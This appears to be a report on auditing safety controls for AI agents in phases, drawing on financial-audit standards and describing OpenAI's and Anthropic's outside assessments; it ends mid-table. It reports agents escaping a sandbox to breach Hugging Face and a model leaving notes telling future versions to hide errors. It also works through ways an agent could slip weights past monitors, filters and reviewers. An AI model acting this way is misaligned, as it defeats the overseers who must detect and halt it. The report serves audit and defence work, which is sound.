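This plan would require more testing because some controls would belong to several phases. Four phases of eight controls would take 32 control tests, compared with 20 in the original plan, and would cover at most 106 of the 190 pairs (56%). The auditor would group controls that guard against the same harm, so the pairs covered should include most of the important ones.

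If the phases can't change, the auditor can add end-to-end exercises. For example, testers could script an agent's attempt to copy a dummy file labelled as model weights at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when few staff are on duty. The auditor would record whether the monitor flags the attempt, how long the reviewer takes, who orders the run to stop, and whether the filter would have blocked the file in the meantime.

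An exercise normally ends at the first control that works, so later controls go untested. To examine them, testers can let the attempt past one control at a time in an isolated copy of the system. Similarly, when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI disabled some protections so that the testers could probe individual parts. UK AISI also tested the complete product and found configuration faults that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI described this end-to-end testing as especially beneficial.

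Incident reconstruction replays a real failure to see what the current controls would have done. OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today.

This is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence than a test on new cases, because OpenAI had used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this type of behaviour. Live agents might also have changed their approach when a new control blocked them, which a recording can't show. And an alert helps only if someone understands it and acts, which didn't happen after the signs in May. An auditor could send the replayed alert to staff without telling them it's a drill, and measure how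 long they take to respond.

Reconstruction also depends on a reliable account of the incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack said the AI agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident.

### A register of assumptions

Auditors can't avoid making assumptions about controls that they haven't tested yet, but they can write them down. A register of assumptions lists what each phase takes for granted and names the phase that has to check it. The invented developer's register might begin like this:

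| Assumption | Phase that relies on it | Where the auditor tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor would catch an agent that used the small gap in the sandbox | 1 | Phase 2, with planted attempts through that gap | False: the monitor doesn't cover sandboxed runs |
| A qualified person reads every flag before the action goes ahead | 2 | Phase 3, with a sample that includes unanswered flags | False: unanswered requests go ahead after 30 minutes |
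| Nobody can change the monitor's threshold without approval | 2 | Phase 4, by comparing every change with an approval | Not yet tested |
| The testing partner's environment has no route to the internet | 1 | At the partner, before each run | Not yet tested |

Each entry should be specific enough that an auditor could prove it false. An entry like "The monitoring team provides additional protection" wouldn't help the next auditor, because almost any monitoring would satisfy it. The first entry identifies the gap and the control that should cover it, so an auditor can design a test.

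When an assumption turns out to be false, the auditor returns to the finding that relied on it. The gap in the sandbox was rated minor only because the monitor was supposed to cover it, so that rating has to change. If different firms carry out the phases, their contracts need to let them read the register and the evidence behind each entry. One person also has to be responsible for the register. Otherwise, each firm may add assumptions for the others to check, and nobody will check them.

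The register contains only the assumptions that someone noticed, and an auditor may not think to record that two controls use the same data feed. To find hidden dependencies, the auditor can ask the owner of each control what data, credentials, models, staff and outside companies the control needs. Sorting the answers by dependency, 100 of them for 20 controls, would show, for example, that the monitor, the log and the alarm for a stopped monitor all fail if one server does.

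### Are there too many combinations to test?

A developer could object that no auditor can test every interaction. Twenty controls that can each work or fail have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Testing just the 190 pairs would take 380 working days at two days each, and the controls would change before the auditor finished.

The objection is right about exhaustive testing, but far fewer tests can still cover a lot. Two controls that share no dependencies and don't protect against the same harm can usually go untested as a pair. Software engineers have also developed ways to cover many pairs in each test. If testers can switch each of the 20 controls on or off in a copy of the system, eight carefully chosen configurations cover all four on-off combinations of every pair. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger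 most of the software failures they examined.

That finding may not carry over to capable agents. An ordinary software fault appears when the right conditions coincide by chance, but an agent can search for a rare combination and try it repeatedly. The Hugging Face incident involved flaws in a shared service, missing monitors and a warning that didn't reach the right people. Testing eight configurations of controls that are either on or off would not reproduce the effect of a slow reviewer or a badly informed manager.

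Testers can also use AI agents to search for combinations of weaknesses. OpenAI is developing automated tests in which its own models regularly try to break the security of its research environments. Repeating these tests is useful because, as OpenAI points out, several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap. The agents can try far more combinations than a human team, but they may miss the same routes as the models that built the defences. An auditor can hide a few known combinations in a test copy of the system and count how many the agents find. If the agents miss a three-step route that a human tester found in a day, their finding nothing in the real system is weak evidence that no such route exists there.

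## How can the results of separate phases support one conclusion?

To draw one conclusion from separate phases, an auditor states what must be true of the controls as a whole, works out how each phase's findings support or weaken that claim, and tests anything that no single phase covered. Listing the phases that passed is not enough, because it leaves out most of this work.

Suppose the invented developer's auditor reports in December that containment, monitoring, human response, and security and release have all passed. Each phase covered only five controls in one quarter, so the four results don't establish that the controls protect against serious harm, though readers would probably take them to mean that. All four results could be correct even if small faults in different phases add up to a large one, a finding from March no longer holds, or the developer lacks a control that belonged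 to none of the groups.

Under the PCAOB standard on auditing controls, a financial auditor's opinion is about a company's controls "taken as a whole". The auditor needs evidence about every important part of the accounts, but doesn't need enough for a separate opinion on each control. An auditor of safety controls can similarly organise the conclusion by harm, using the findings from all the phases to assess each one.

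### Adding up deficiencies

Financial auditors combine their findings by adding up the deficiencies they find. Under the PCAOB standard, the severity of a deficiency depends on how large an error in the accounts it could lead to, and on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to catch that error. It doesn't depend on whether an error has happened. By the same reasoning, a credential that lets every agent open the weight store is as severe a deficiency before any agent uses it as after.

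A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. A single material weakness makes a company's controls ineffective. Deficiencies that affect the same account can together be a material weakness even if each is less severe, so the auditor has to consider them as a group.

For safety controls, the auditor can group deficiencies by the harm they make more likely. Suppose the phases at the invented developer turn up three small faults:

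- The filter on outgoing traffic still allows two file-sharing sites that nobody uses (phase 1).
- The action monitor ignores transfers smaller than one gigabyte (phase 2).
- The duty manager reads the report on small transfers only on weekday mornings (phase 3).

Auditors in each phase could reasonably rate the fault they found as minor. Together, these faults let an agent upload the model weights in pieces on a Friday night, and nobody would notice until Monday.

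Another control can make a deficiency less severe. Under the PCAOB standard, such a compensating control counts only if it works precisely enough to prevent or detect a material error. A weekly review of network traffic might make up for an untidy record of transfers, but not for a filter that lets model weights out, because the weights could be gone for days before the review. In a phased audit, the compensating control often belongs to another phase, so the first auditor should leave the deficiency's rating open until that phase has tested the control.

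This method works only if someone reports the minor deficiencies. The PCAOB standard doesn't require auditors to search for deficiencies that, alone or combined, fall short of a material weakness. A single auditor who sees all the controls can judge which minor deficiencies might combine, but an auditor who sees only monitoring can't and should therefore report every deficiency found. Under the standard, auditors also should not state that they noted no lesser deficiencies, since they haven't done the work to support that statement.

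Financial accounts also have a common unit, money, so an auditor can add an error of $2 million to one of $3 million. There is no agreed way to add a 2% chance of losing the model's weights to a 3% chance of losing the backups. Deciding whether a combination of deficiencies amounts to a material weakness therefore takes more judgement in a safety audit than in a financial one.

### Relying on other auditors

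If separate firms carry out the phases, one of them must be responsible for the conclusion. Financial auditors face this problem when other firms audit some of a company's subsidiaries. Under ISA 600, the international standard on group audits, the group auditor is responsible for the opinion on the whole group. It directs and reviews the other firms' work, and its report doesn't mention them unless the law requires it. US rules also allow the lead auditor to refer to another firm's report as part of the basis for its own, which shows readers how the firms have divided the responsibility. In an audit of controls, the PCAOB standard still requires the lead auditor to participate enough in the work to justify its role as lead.

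ISA 600 addresses the risk that the errors separate audit teams tolerate will add up to more than the whole audit can allow. Suppose a group's accounts can tolerate errors of $10 million in total. If four teams each ignore errors of up to $10 million, the accounts could be wrong by $40 million without any team objecting. The group auditor therefore has to set a lower limit for each team than for the group. Similarly, if an AI developer can tolerate a 1% chance of weight theft in a year, four firms can't each accept a 1% chance in their own phase, because the combined chance could exceed the developer's limit.

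A lead auditor can also use tests by the company's own staff. Under the PCAOB standard, whether the auditor can rely on them depends on the staff's competence and objectivity, and a low degree of either rules it out. The riskier the control, the more the auditor has to test personally. At the invented developer, the lead auditor might accept an internal audit team's records of reviewer training but should test the action monitor directly.

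Suppliers raise a similar question. SOC 2 reports can treat a supplier's controls in two ways:

| Method | What the report covers | If an outside partner runs the developer's cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | The supplier's relevant controls as well as the client's | The auditor checks that the partner's machines have no route to the internet |
| Carve-out | The client's controls, including its oversight of the supplier, with a list of what the client assumes the supplier does | "The partner isolates its test machines" appears as an assumption |

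The inclusive method gives readers more information, but the supplier has to open its systems to another company's auditor. A carve-out is easier to arrange and does not mislead readers, provided someone tests the listed assumptions.

The supplier's own audit report may fill the gap. Before relying on such a report, a financial auditor following the PCAOB standard compares its dates, scope and results with the evidence needed, and asks about the reputation, competence and independence of the firm that wrote it. If the report covers only the period up to 30 June, the developer's auditor has no evidence about the supplier's machines for the second half of the year. If it excludes a cloud provider that the supplier uses, the auditor would need to find a separate report on that provider.

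These methods establish who is responsible, but they don't ensure that anyone checks how the parts work together. A group auditor checks how the subsidiaries' figures combine into one set of accounts. A developer's lead auditor similarly needs to test the assumptions made in each phase about the others.

### Building a safety case

A safety case makes the connections between phases explicit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes their history in safety-critical industries. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. In each phase of an audit, the auditors can support a named claim and state what they are assuming about the other phases.

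Suppose the main claim is that the invented developer's agents are very unlikely to copy the weights of an unreleased model outside the company during internal use. The argument might look like this:

| Phase | Claim it supports | Assumption it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files can leave the agents' network only through the filter, which blocks unapproved addresses | Nobody adds an address without approval (phase 4) |
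| 2 | The monitor holds at least 95% of attempts to copy weights | A qualified person decides on each held action (phase 3) |
| 3 | Reviewers reject the attempts that reach them | The logs they read are accurate (phase 2) |
| 4 | Nobody weakens these controls without approval | The other phases have identified every setting that matters (phases 1 to 3) |

All four claims could be true and the main claim still false, for example if an employee's laptop can read the weight store and an agent can use the laptop. The safety case therefore also needs an argument that the four claims together are enough to establish the main claim. A list of passed phases doesn't include that argument, so nobody has to write or defend it.

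The structure also shows which claims to reconsider when something changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and the conditions under which they are valid, and that they lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. If an engineer adds an unapproved address in October, the phase 1 claim lapses, and so does the main claim until the auditor has new evidence.

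OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

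The September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers:

- clean up training data, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their test environments;
- track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress;
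- attack their own sandboxes with models from the current training run, and fix the gaps they find;
- store records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them;
- run live monitoring that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected run.

An auditor could turn each recommendation into a claim and assign it to a phase. The order would matter, because most claims depend on accurate records. If the auditor found during the record-keeping phase that agents could edit their own transcripts, the auditor would have to reopen every finding based on those transcripts. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express noted, so a safety case that followed them would not support claims about how employees or customers use the finished model.

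A safety case can also leave out risks if the boundary that safety engineers first draw around the system is too small (Long, 2026, *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*). For example, a safety case for OpenAI's sandbox that treated the internal package service as outside the system would have missed the route that agents took to the internet in July.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that the method can work for the most capable models. He criticises proposals that would make a developer halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors will have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to approve. Companies could then continue dangerous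 work with the auditors' approval.

This is a good reason to distrust a safety case whose main claim is that a powerful model is safe. It is a weaker reason to distrust narrower claims, such as a claim that no training run had internet access between April and June, which an auditor can check against network records. But careful evidence for narrow claims can make a broad one look proven. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing the broadest claim that the evidence supports and saying plainly that the conclusion goes no further.

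### Combining confidence levels

Some findings come with a confidence level, which has to be recalculated when the findings are combined. A method that produces conclusions at 95% confidence is wrong at most 5% of the time. Suppose each of the four phases ends with such a conclusion, for example that the failure rate of its most important control is below 5%. The chance that all four conclusions are right may be much lower than 95%.

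In the worst case, the errors never coincide. The chance that at least one conclusion is wrong is then 4 × 5% = 20%, so the auditor can guarantee only 80% confidence in all four together. If the errors were independent, the joint confidence would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. In general, for conclusions with error rates *α*₁ to *α*ₖ:

joint confidence ≥ 1 − (*α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + *α*ₖ)

To guarantee 95% confidence overall, the auditor has to divide the allowed 5% error rate among the phases. With four phases and equal shares, each conclusion can have an error rate of 1.25%, so it needs 98.75% confidence. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction.

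| Number of conclusions | Joint guarantee if each has 95% confidence | Confidence each needs for 95% jointly | Clean tests each needs to show a failure rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 4 | 80% | 98.75% | 86 |
| 20 | 0% | 99.75% | 117 |

An auditor who reaches a separate conclusion at 95% confidence about each of the invented developer's 20 controls has no guaranteed level of confidence in all 20 conclusions together. Doubling the number of tests for each control is enough to reach 95% confidence in all of them. The auditor can also divide the 5% total allowed chance of error unequally, giving a larger share to the controls that are most expensive to test.

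Even with the correction, finding that all four failure rates are below 5% doesn't mean that fewer than 5% of dangerous actions succeed. If the monitor misses 5% of them and reviewers wrongly approve 5% of those it flags, 9.75% get through. Where one control backs up another, the overall failure rate depends on how often both fail at once. The calculation also accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for tests that the agents recognised, controls that changed after their tests, or design findings, which rest on judgement and have no error rate.

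### Average scores and false precision

Averaging the results can hide the failure of an essential control. Suppose 19 controls each score 95 out of 100, and a twentieth, the limits on agents' credentials, scores zero because any agent can open the stored model weights. The average is about 90. Even if the credential limits count five times as much as any other control, the average is still about 75.

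Before testing, the auditor should decide which controls are essential to preventing each harm and set a minimum score for each control. If a control misses its minimum, that failure determines the conclusion about that harm, regardless of the other scores. Averaging the scores would let good results in one area make up for bad results in another, so excellent reviewer training could offset poor security for the stored model weights. The list of essential controls has to be short, or every developer would fail over something trivial.

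Numbers can also make weak evidence look precise. If the auditor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the agents recognised the tests, the last two digits of 98.75% are meaningless. The PCAOB standard lets auditors judge whether there is a "reasonable possibility" of a misstatement without giving a percentage.

Verbal risk ratings can hide disagreement, because two auditors can both write "low risk" when one means one in ten and the other means one in a thousand. A sensible approach is to publish figures for whatever the auditors measured, together with the conditions those figures depend on, and to use words for the overall judgement. Multiplying measured rates by guesses to get a single probability of disaster would produce a figure that looks more precise than it is and hides the guesses behind it.

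Brundage and colleagues propose another way to express how much confidence an audit deserves. Their four AI Assurance Levels reflect how much the auditors had to take on trust. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the highest level, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. If three phases at the invented developer reached the second level and monitoring reached only the first, the auditors shouldn't claim the second level for a conclusion that depends on monitoring.

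### Clean, qualified and adverse conclusions

An auditor can reach a clean conclusion, a qualified one ("effective, except for …"), an adverse one ("not effective") or none. Choosing between them depends on what the auditor found and on what the auditor was unable to examine. The international standards for auditing accounts, in ISA 705, differ from the PCAOB rules for auditing controls:

| What the auditor has | Accounts, under ISA 705 | Controls, under the PCAOB standard |
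|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence and no serious fault | Clean | Clean |
| A serious fault in one area | Qualified | Adverse |
| Serious faults that affect the whole | Adverse | Adverse |
| Important evidence missing in one area | Qualified | None |
| Important evidence missing across the whole | None | None |

A scope limitation never leads to an adverse conclusion by itself, because missing evidence doesn't show that a control failed. The auditor can still reach a clean conclusion if the same evidence is available elsewhere. For example, if the developer can't produce its log of approvals, a complete copy from the software supplier may be enough.

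The PCAOB rules are stricter about unfinished work. If a restriction keeps the auditor from doing necessary work, the auditor must withdraw or issue a disclaimer, a statement that they express no opinion. Managers' refusal to sign the required written statements counts as such a restriction. The disclaimer must give the reasons and describe any material weakness the auditor found. It must not list the tests the auditor completed, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer.

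Without that last rule, a developer that refused access in phase 4 could publish three favourable phase reports and let readers assume that the fourth was a formality.

SOC 2 auditors can give qualified opinions, and a safety auditor will often want to do the same. Saying nothing about 19 controls because one team was unavailable would waste a year's work. But a conclusion such as "The controls were effective, except that the auditor could not examine the training sandbox" is nearly worthless if most paths to a severe harm begin in that sandbox. A workable rule would allow a qualified conclusion only when the remaining findings support a claim about each severe harm. Otherwise, the auditor should give no overall conclusion.

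### A conclusion about the invented developer

Suppose the invented developer corrected all the faults described in earlier examples before 1 January, and the auditor has kept most findings up to date through the year. In November, three matters are still open:

| Open matter | What the phase reports say | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| A stale finding | Phase 1: the filter on outgoing traffic blocked every forbidden transfer in February | The developer replaced the filter's software on 1 September |
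| A compensated deficiency | Phase 1: the sandbox has a small gap, which is minor because the action monitor would detect any agent that used it | Phase 2 included no attempts through the gap |
| A handoff | Phase 2: the monitor sends alerts about sandboxed runs. Phase 3: duty managers respond well to the alerts they receive | Whether every alert reaches a duty manager |

The developer's only recorded deficiency is a minor one, a gap in the sandbox. But if the auditor follows an agent along the threat path, every barrier after that gap is unproven. The monitor may not detect the agent's escape, and if it does, the alert may not reach anyone who can halt the run. When the agent tries to send the weights out of the company, it meets a filter that the auditor has never tested.

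Besides testing the last phase's own five controls, the auditor therefore has to repeat the phase 1 tests on the new version of the filter, check the filter for outages since September, and do roll-forward work on the old version up to that date.

Testers script 59 substantially different attempts to leave the sandbox through the gap, with the monitor set as it is in daily use. The auditor has decided beforehand that a miss rate below 5% is low enough, so the monitor has to detect all 59. The auditor also checks that the monitor was running on sandboxed work all year.

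To check the handoff, a program compares the alerts on the monitor's list with those that duty managers received. If the monitor sent 1,200 alerts during the year, the program can check all of them, so the auditor doesn't need a sample.

If all three tests succeed, the auditor can write: "The developer's controls had a suitable design and operated effectively throughout the year, in all material respects, against the stated objectives." The auditor would still describe the gap in the sandbox in the report and name the monitor as the control that compensates for it.

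Suppose instead that the monitor detects only 40 of the 59 attempts. The new filter might still keep the weights inside the company, but it can't stop an agent outside the sandbox from deleting backups. The gap is then a material weakness, and the conclusion is adverse: "The controls were not effective, because agents could leave the sandbox without detection and damage internal systems."

The wording also changes if the developer doesn't let the auditor do the work:

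| Work not done | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Test of the new filter only | Qualified: "Except for the possible effects of the filter on outgoing traffic after 1 September, which the auditor could not test, the controls were effective" |
| Attempts through the gap only | None, because the auditor can't say whether anyone would detect an agent outside the sandbox |
| All three tests | None: "The auditor expresses no opinion on whether the developer's controls were effective" |

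The qualified wording in the first row is defensible because the auditor has shown that the monitor detects escapes and that alerts reach someone who can halt the run. If alerting that person and halting the run took longer than copying the weights, the filter would be essential and the auditor could give no conclusion. Under the PCAOB rules, the auditor would have to disclaim in all three rows. If the auditor has access but has run out of time, none of these wordings is appropriate, and the auditor should finish the work and publish later.

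The developer may fix the gap in January and ask for a better conclusion. US financial auditors have a separate procedure for this, under PCAOB's *AS 6115*. The auditor examines whether a previously reported material weakness still exists on a stated date, and gives an opinion on that weakness only, not on the controls as a whole. Similarly, a successful test of the developer's fix on 20 January would show that the gap was closed by then, but wouldn't change the adverse conclusion about the previous year.

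An auditor should report a fix as the developer's claim until someone has tested it. METR and Redwood Research did this in October 2026, after a pilot review found new vulnerabilities at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and they said they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

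### How often reports on financial controls miss weaknesses

US companies have published reports on their financial controls since 2004 under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so researchers can compare these reports with problems discovered later. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors traceable to weak controls, so every company in the sample had a weakness to report. Only 32.4% reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. The other companies and their auditors had reported that the controls were effective.

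A later study by the same researchers and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them, about 20%, had reported material weaknesses before announcing the correction, according to Global Compliance News. The two samples differ, so the lower figure doesn't show that reporting got worse.

The share of clean reports that are wrong also depends on how common weaknesses are, so neither figure measures it. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 companies, detect 32.4% of material weaknesses and raise no false alarms. If 50 companies have a weakness, the auditors miss about 34, and roughly 3% of their clean reports are wrong. If 500 companies have one, they miss 338, and 40% of their clean reports are wrong. Controls on AI agents are new and change quickly, so an audit of them may be closer to the second case.

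The figures may also misstate how well auditors detect weaknesses. A company that reports a weakness early may fix it before it causes an error in its accounts, and then the company never enters the sample. But the sample also leaves out errors that nobody found. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses didn't lead to a correction.

Incentives seem to affect what companies report. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to disclose an existing weakness if they were larger, needed outside capital, or paid their auditor more for other services. Disclosure was more likely when the auditor put in more effort or when the company had recently changed its auditor or managers. An earlier study, *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, compared 56 companies that reported material weaknesses only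 in amended reports for 2004 with 344 that reported them in their original reports. Companies were also more likely to report late if they were larger, used a Big 4 auditor, or paid their auditor a high share of non-audit fees. These are correlations, but leading AI developers are large and raise a great deal of outside capital, so they resemble the companies that disclosed less.

Companies can even be worse off for reporting honestly. In the later study, companies that had disclosed their weaknesses before correcting their accounts were more likely to be penalised than those that hadn't, according to the American Accounting Association. The researchers called for stricter enforcement against misleading reports on controls, but conceded that this would be difficult because such reports involve so much judgement.

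## How are outside assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic staged?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each divided their outside assessments among several organisations, with different questions, dates and access. Anthropic set out its programme on 15 October 2026. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November and described them as a first phase. OpenAI's assessors are embedded, which means they work inside the company for a time with access to some of its internal systems and staff.

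Both programmes began with a pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports that Anthropic promised independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to. OpenAI's November assessments focus on models' alignment and the safeguards around them during training and internal use. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) reports that OpenAI also presents the assessments as support for its commitments under September's White House accord.

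### OpenAI's four assessors

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending a team of six for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). For example, a model might switch off a monitor, or alter training data so that the next model is harder to correct.

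For the first stage of this work, OpenAI promises to give Apollo selected models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. Apollo can also question researchers and run its own tests. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims and specific models and evaluation periods.

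METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records from that run. Within the agreed limits, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would examine monitors, but as of November they had not settled its scope.

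Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations. The company runs these tests after the main training to find deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The work will last six weeks from early December, so it should end around mid-January 2027. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and to the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documents, and use some of their own tools.

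The two organisations intend to follow the first six weeks with about eight weeks of work in early 2027. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan to provide more models, deeper access to the evaluations, and information on how their results affect release decisions. The information on release decisions would make the follow-up much more useful to an auditor, because the first six weeks can show whether a test detects deception but not whether anyone delays a release when it does.

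Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use the company's software to monitor training runs, debug undesired behaviour and improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

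Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to building a control than auditing one. If OpenAI adopts Goodfire's software as a monitor, another organisation should test it, because Goodfire would otherwise be judging its own product.

### Would Apollo's four claims answer its question?

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (1 October 2026) divides its question into four claims and argues that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely. OpenAI's description in November differs slightly.

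| Claim | Apollo's version in October | OpenAI's version in November |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training did not reward subversion | The same |
| 2 | Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | Strong tests do not elicit subversion |
| 3 | The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment | The same, for internal use |
| 4 | Subversive reasoning would be detected | Subversive reasoning would be detectable |

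The second and fourth claims are weaker in the November version. A test can fail to elicit subversion because the model recognised the test, so the result alone doesn't show that the model has no such tendency. Reasoning can be detectable but go undetected, for example if the monitor that could catch it is switched off. In an auditor's terms, "detectable" is mainly about design, while "detected" also requires the monitor to operate. Apollo's November announcement also uses "detectable". The difference may be only in wording, but Apollo's report should specify which version it tested.

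OpenAI says Apollo will assess the claims in two stages. Apollo plans two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. If the reports match the stages, Apollo will assess claim 1 first and the other three later.

It makes sense to assess claims 3 and 4 together, because finding no attempts during internal use means little if nobody could have noticed them. Suppose a model made ten attempts and the monitors had a 20% chance of detecting each one. If the detections were independent, the monitors would have an 11% chance of missing all ten. With an 80% chance of detecting each attempt, that would fall to about one in ten million. But if the model used the same trick every time, the monitors might catch either all ten attempts or none, and the chance of missing them all could be as high as 20% even with the 80% detection rate.

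Claim 1 also depends on claim 4, because Apollo can't find out whether training rewarded subversion unless it can recognise subversion in the training records. The evidence can be obvious. UA.News mentions OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. But a model might learn to pursue the same aim without writing it down, and a search of its reasoning would then find nothing. Apollo's first report should therefore list the legibility of the model's reasoning as an assumption for the second stage to test.

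The same problem could affect all four claims. If training penalised models for expressing subversive intentions, it might have taught them to act on those intentions without expressing them. The training records, tests and internal logs would then all show no sign of subversion for the same reason, so their agreement would add little confidence.

Apollo asks whether models *ever* attempt subversion, but even if all four claims were true, they would support a narrower answer than that question seems to call for. With access to particular models and periods, Apollo could conclude that those models probably made no attempts of a kind its methods could detect. It couldn't conclude the same about a model outside the agreement or the next model OpenAI trains. The claims also don't cover other dangers, such as an employee stealing model weights or a user persuading a model to help with an attack.

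### METR's proposal and its agreed scope

METR published a broader plan in October. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three parts:

- alignment: analyse a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment;
- control: analyse whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
- acceleration of AI research: analyse how much automation is speeding up the growth of models' capabilities.

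The agreement with OpenAI covers only some of this. The alignment assessment is limited to one training run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR proposed. The second assessment, of monitors, is closest to METR's control question but has no agreed scope. Neither assessment covers the acceleration of AI research.

Studying one run in depth lets METR trace how a behaviour developed from one checkpoint to the next, which would be impossible in a quick survey of 20 models. But the largest run may not be representative. If a smaller run used a badly designed reward, or employees gave a model tools it never had in training, METR could do its work perfectly and still miss the resulting failures.

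The scope of the monitor assessment matters because METR and Redwood Research have already found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Their findings describe the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the pilot.

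An auditor would therefore begin the second assessment with the faults found in the pilot, whose fixes the two organisations hadn't verified, and then test what OpenAI has added since. If the agreed scope leaves out those faults, readers may assume that METR has confirmed the fixes.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's programme has three tiers of access. Readers need to know which tier an assessor had, because a finding of no problems is much weaker evidence from someone who read only policy documents than from someone who searched the internal logs. METR has a team of six at Anthropic, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, reviews one chapter of a risk report. The consulting firm Accenture is also involved, but its role is too unclear to count as coverage of any particular control.

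In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) assessed a single section of Anthropic's February risk report, on AI research and development, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey about how people used its model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the level of detail and framing of its questions. It also noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

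METR could do this because a risk report contains an argument, and an outsider can test whether the evidence supports it, which is valuable even without access to every system. However, someone reviewing a chapter is mainly reviewing the developer's reasoning. If Anthropic writes in the chapter that a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests, the reviewer can ask how the company measured that figure, but needs logs or new tests to find out whether the classifier worked every day in October.

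Chapters can also depend on one another. Suppose a chapter on biological risk argues that classifiers stop the public from getting dangerous help. That argument fails if a thief can copy the model's weights and run it without the classifiers, but the controls against theft may be in a different chapter. The argument then assumes that the weights are protected, and someone else has to check that assumption.

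### The two programmes together

The table below describes the two programmes in the terms of a phased audit. The third column is an interpretation, because the organisations don't generally classify their work this way. A dash marks a detail missing from the table's sources.

| Developer and assessor | Control or claim examined | Design or operation | Duration of the work | Lifecycle stage | Who combines the results |
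|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Four claims about subversion | Both | Four months | Training and internal use | Apollo, for its own four claims |
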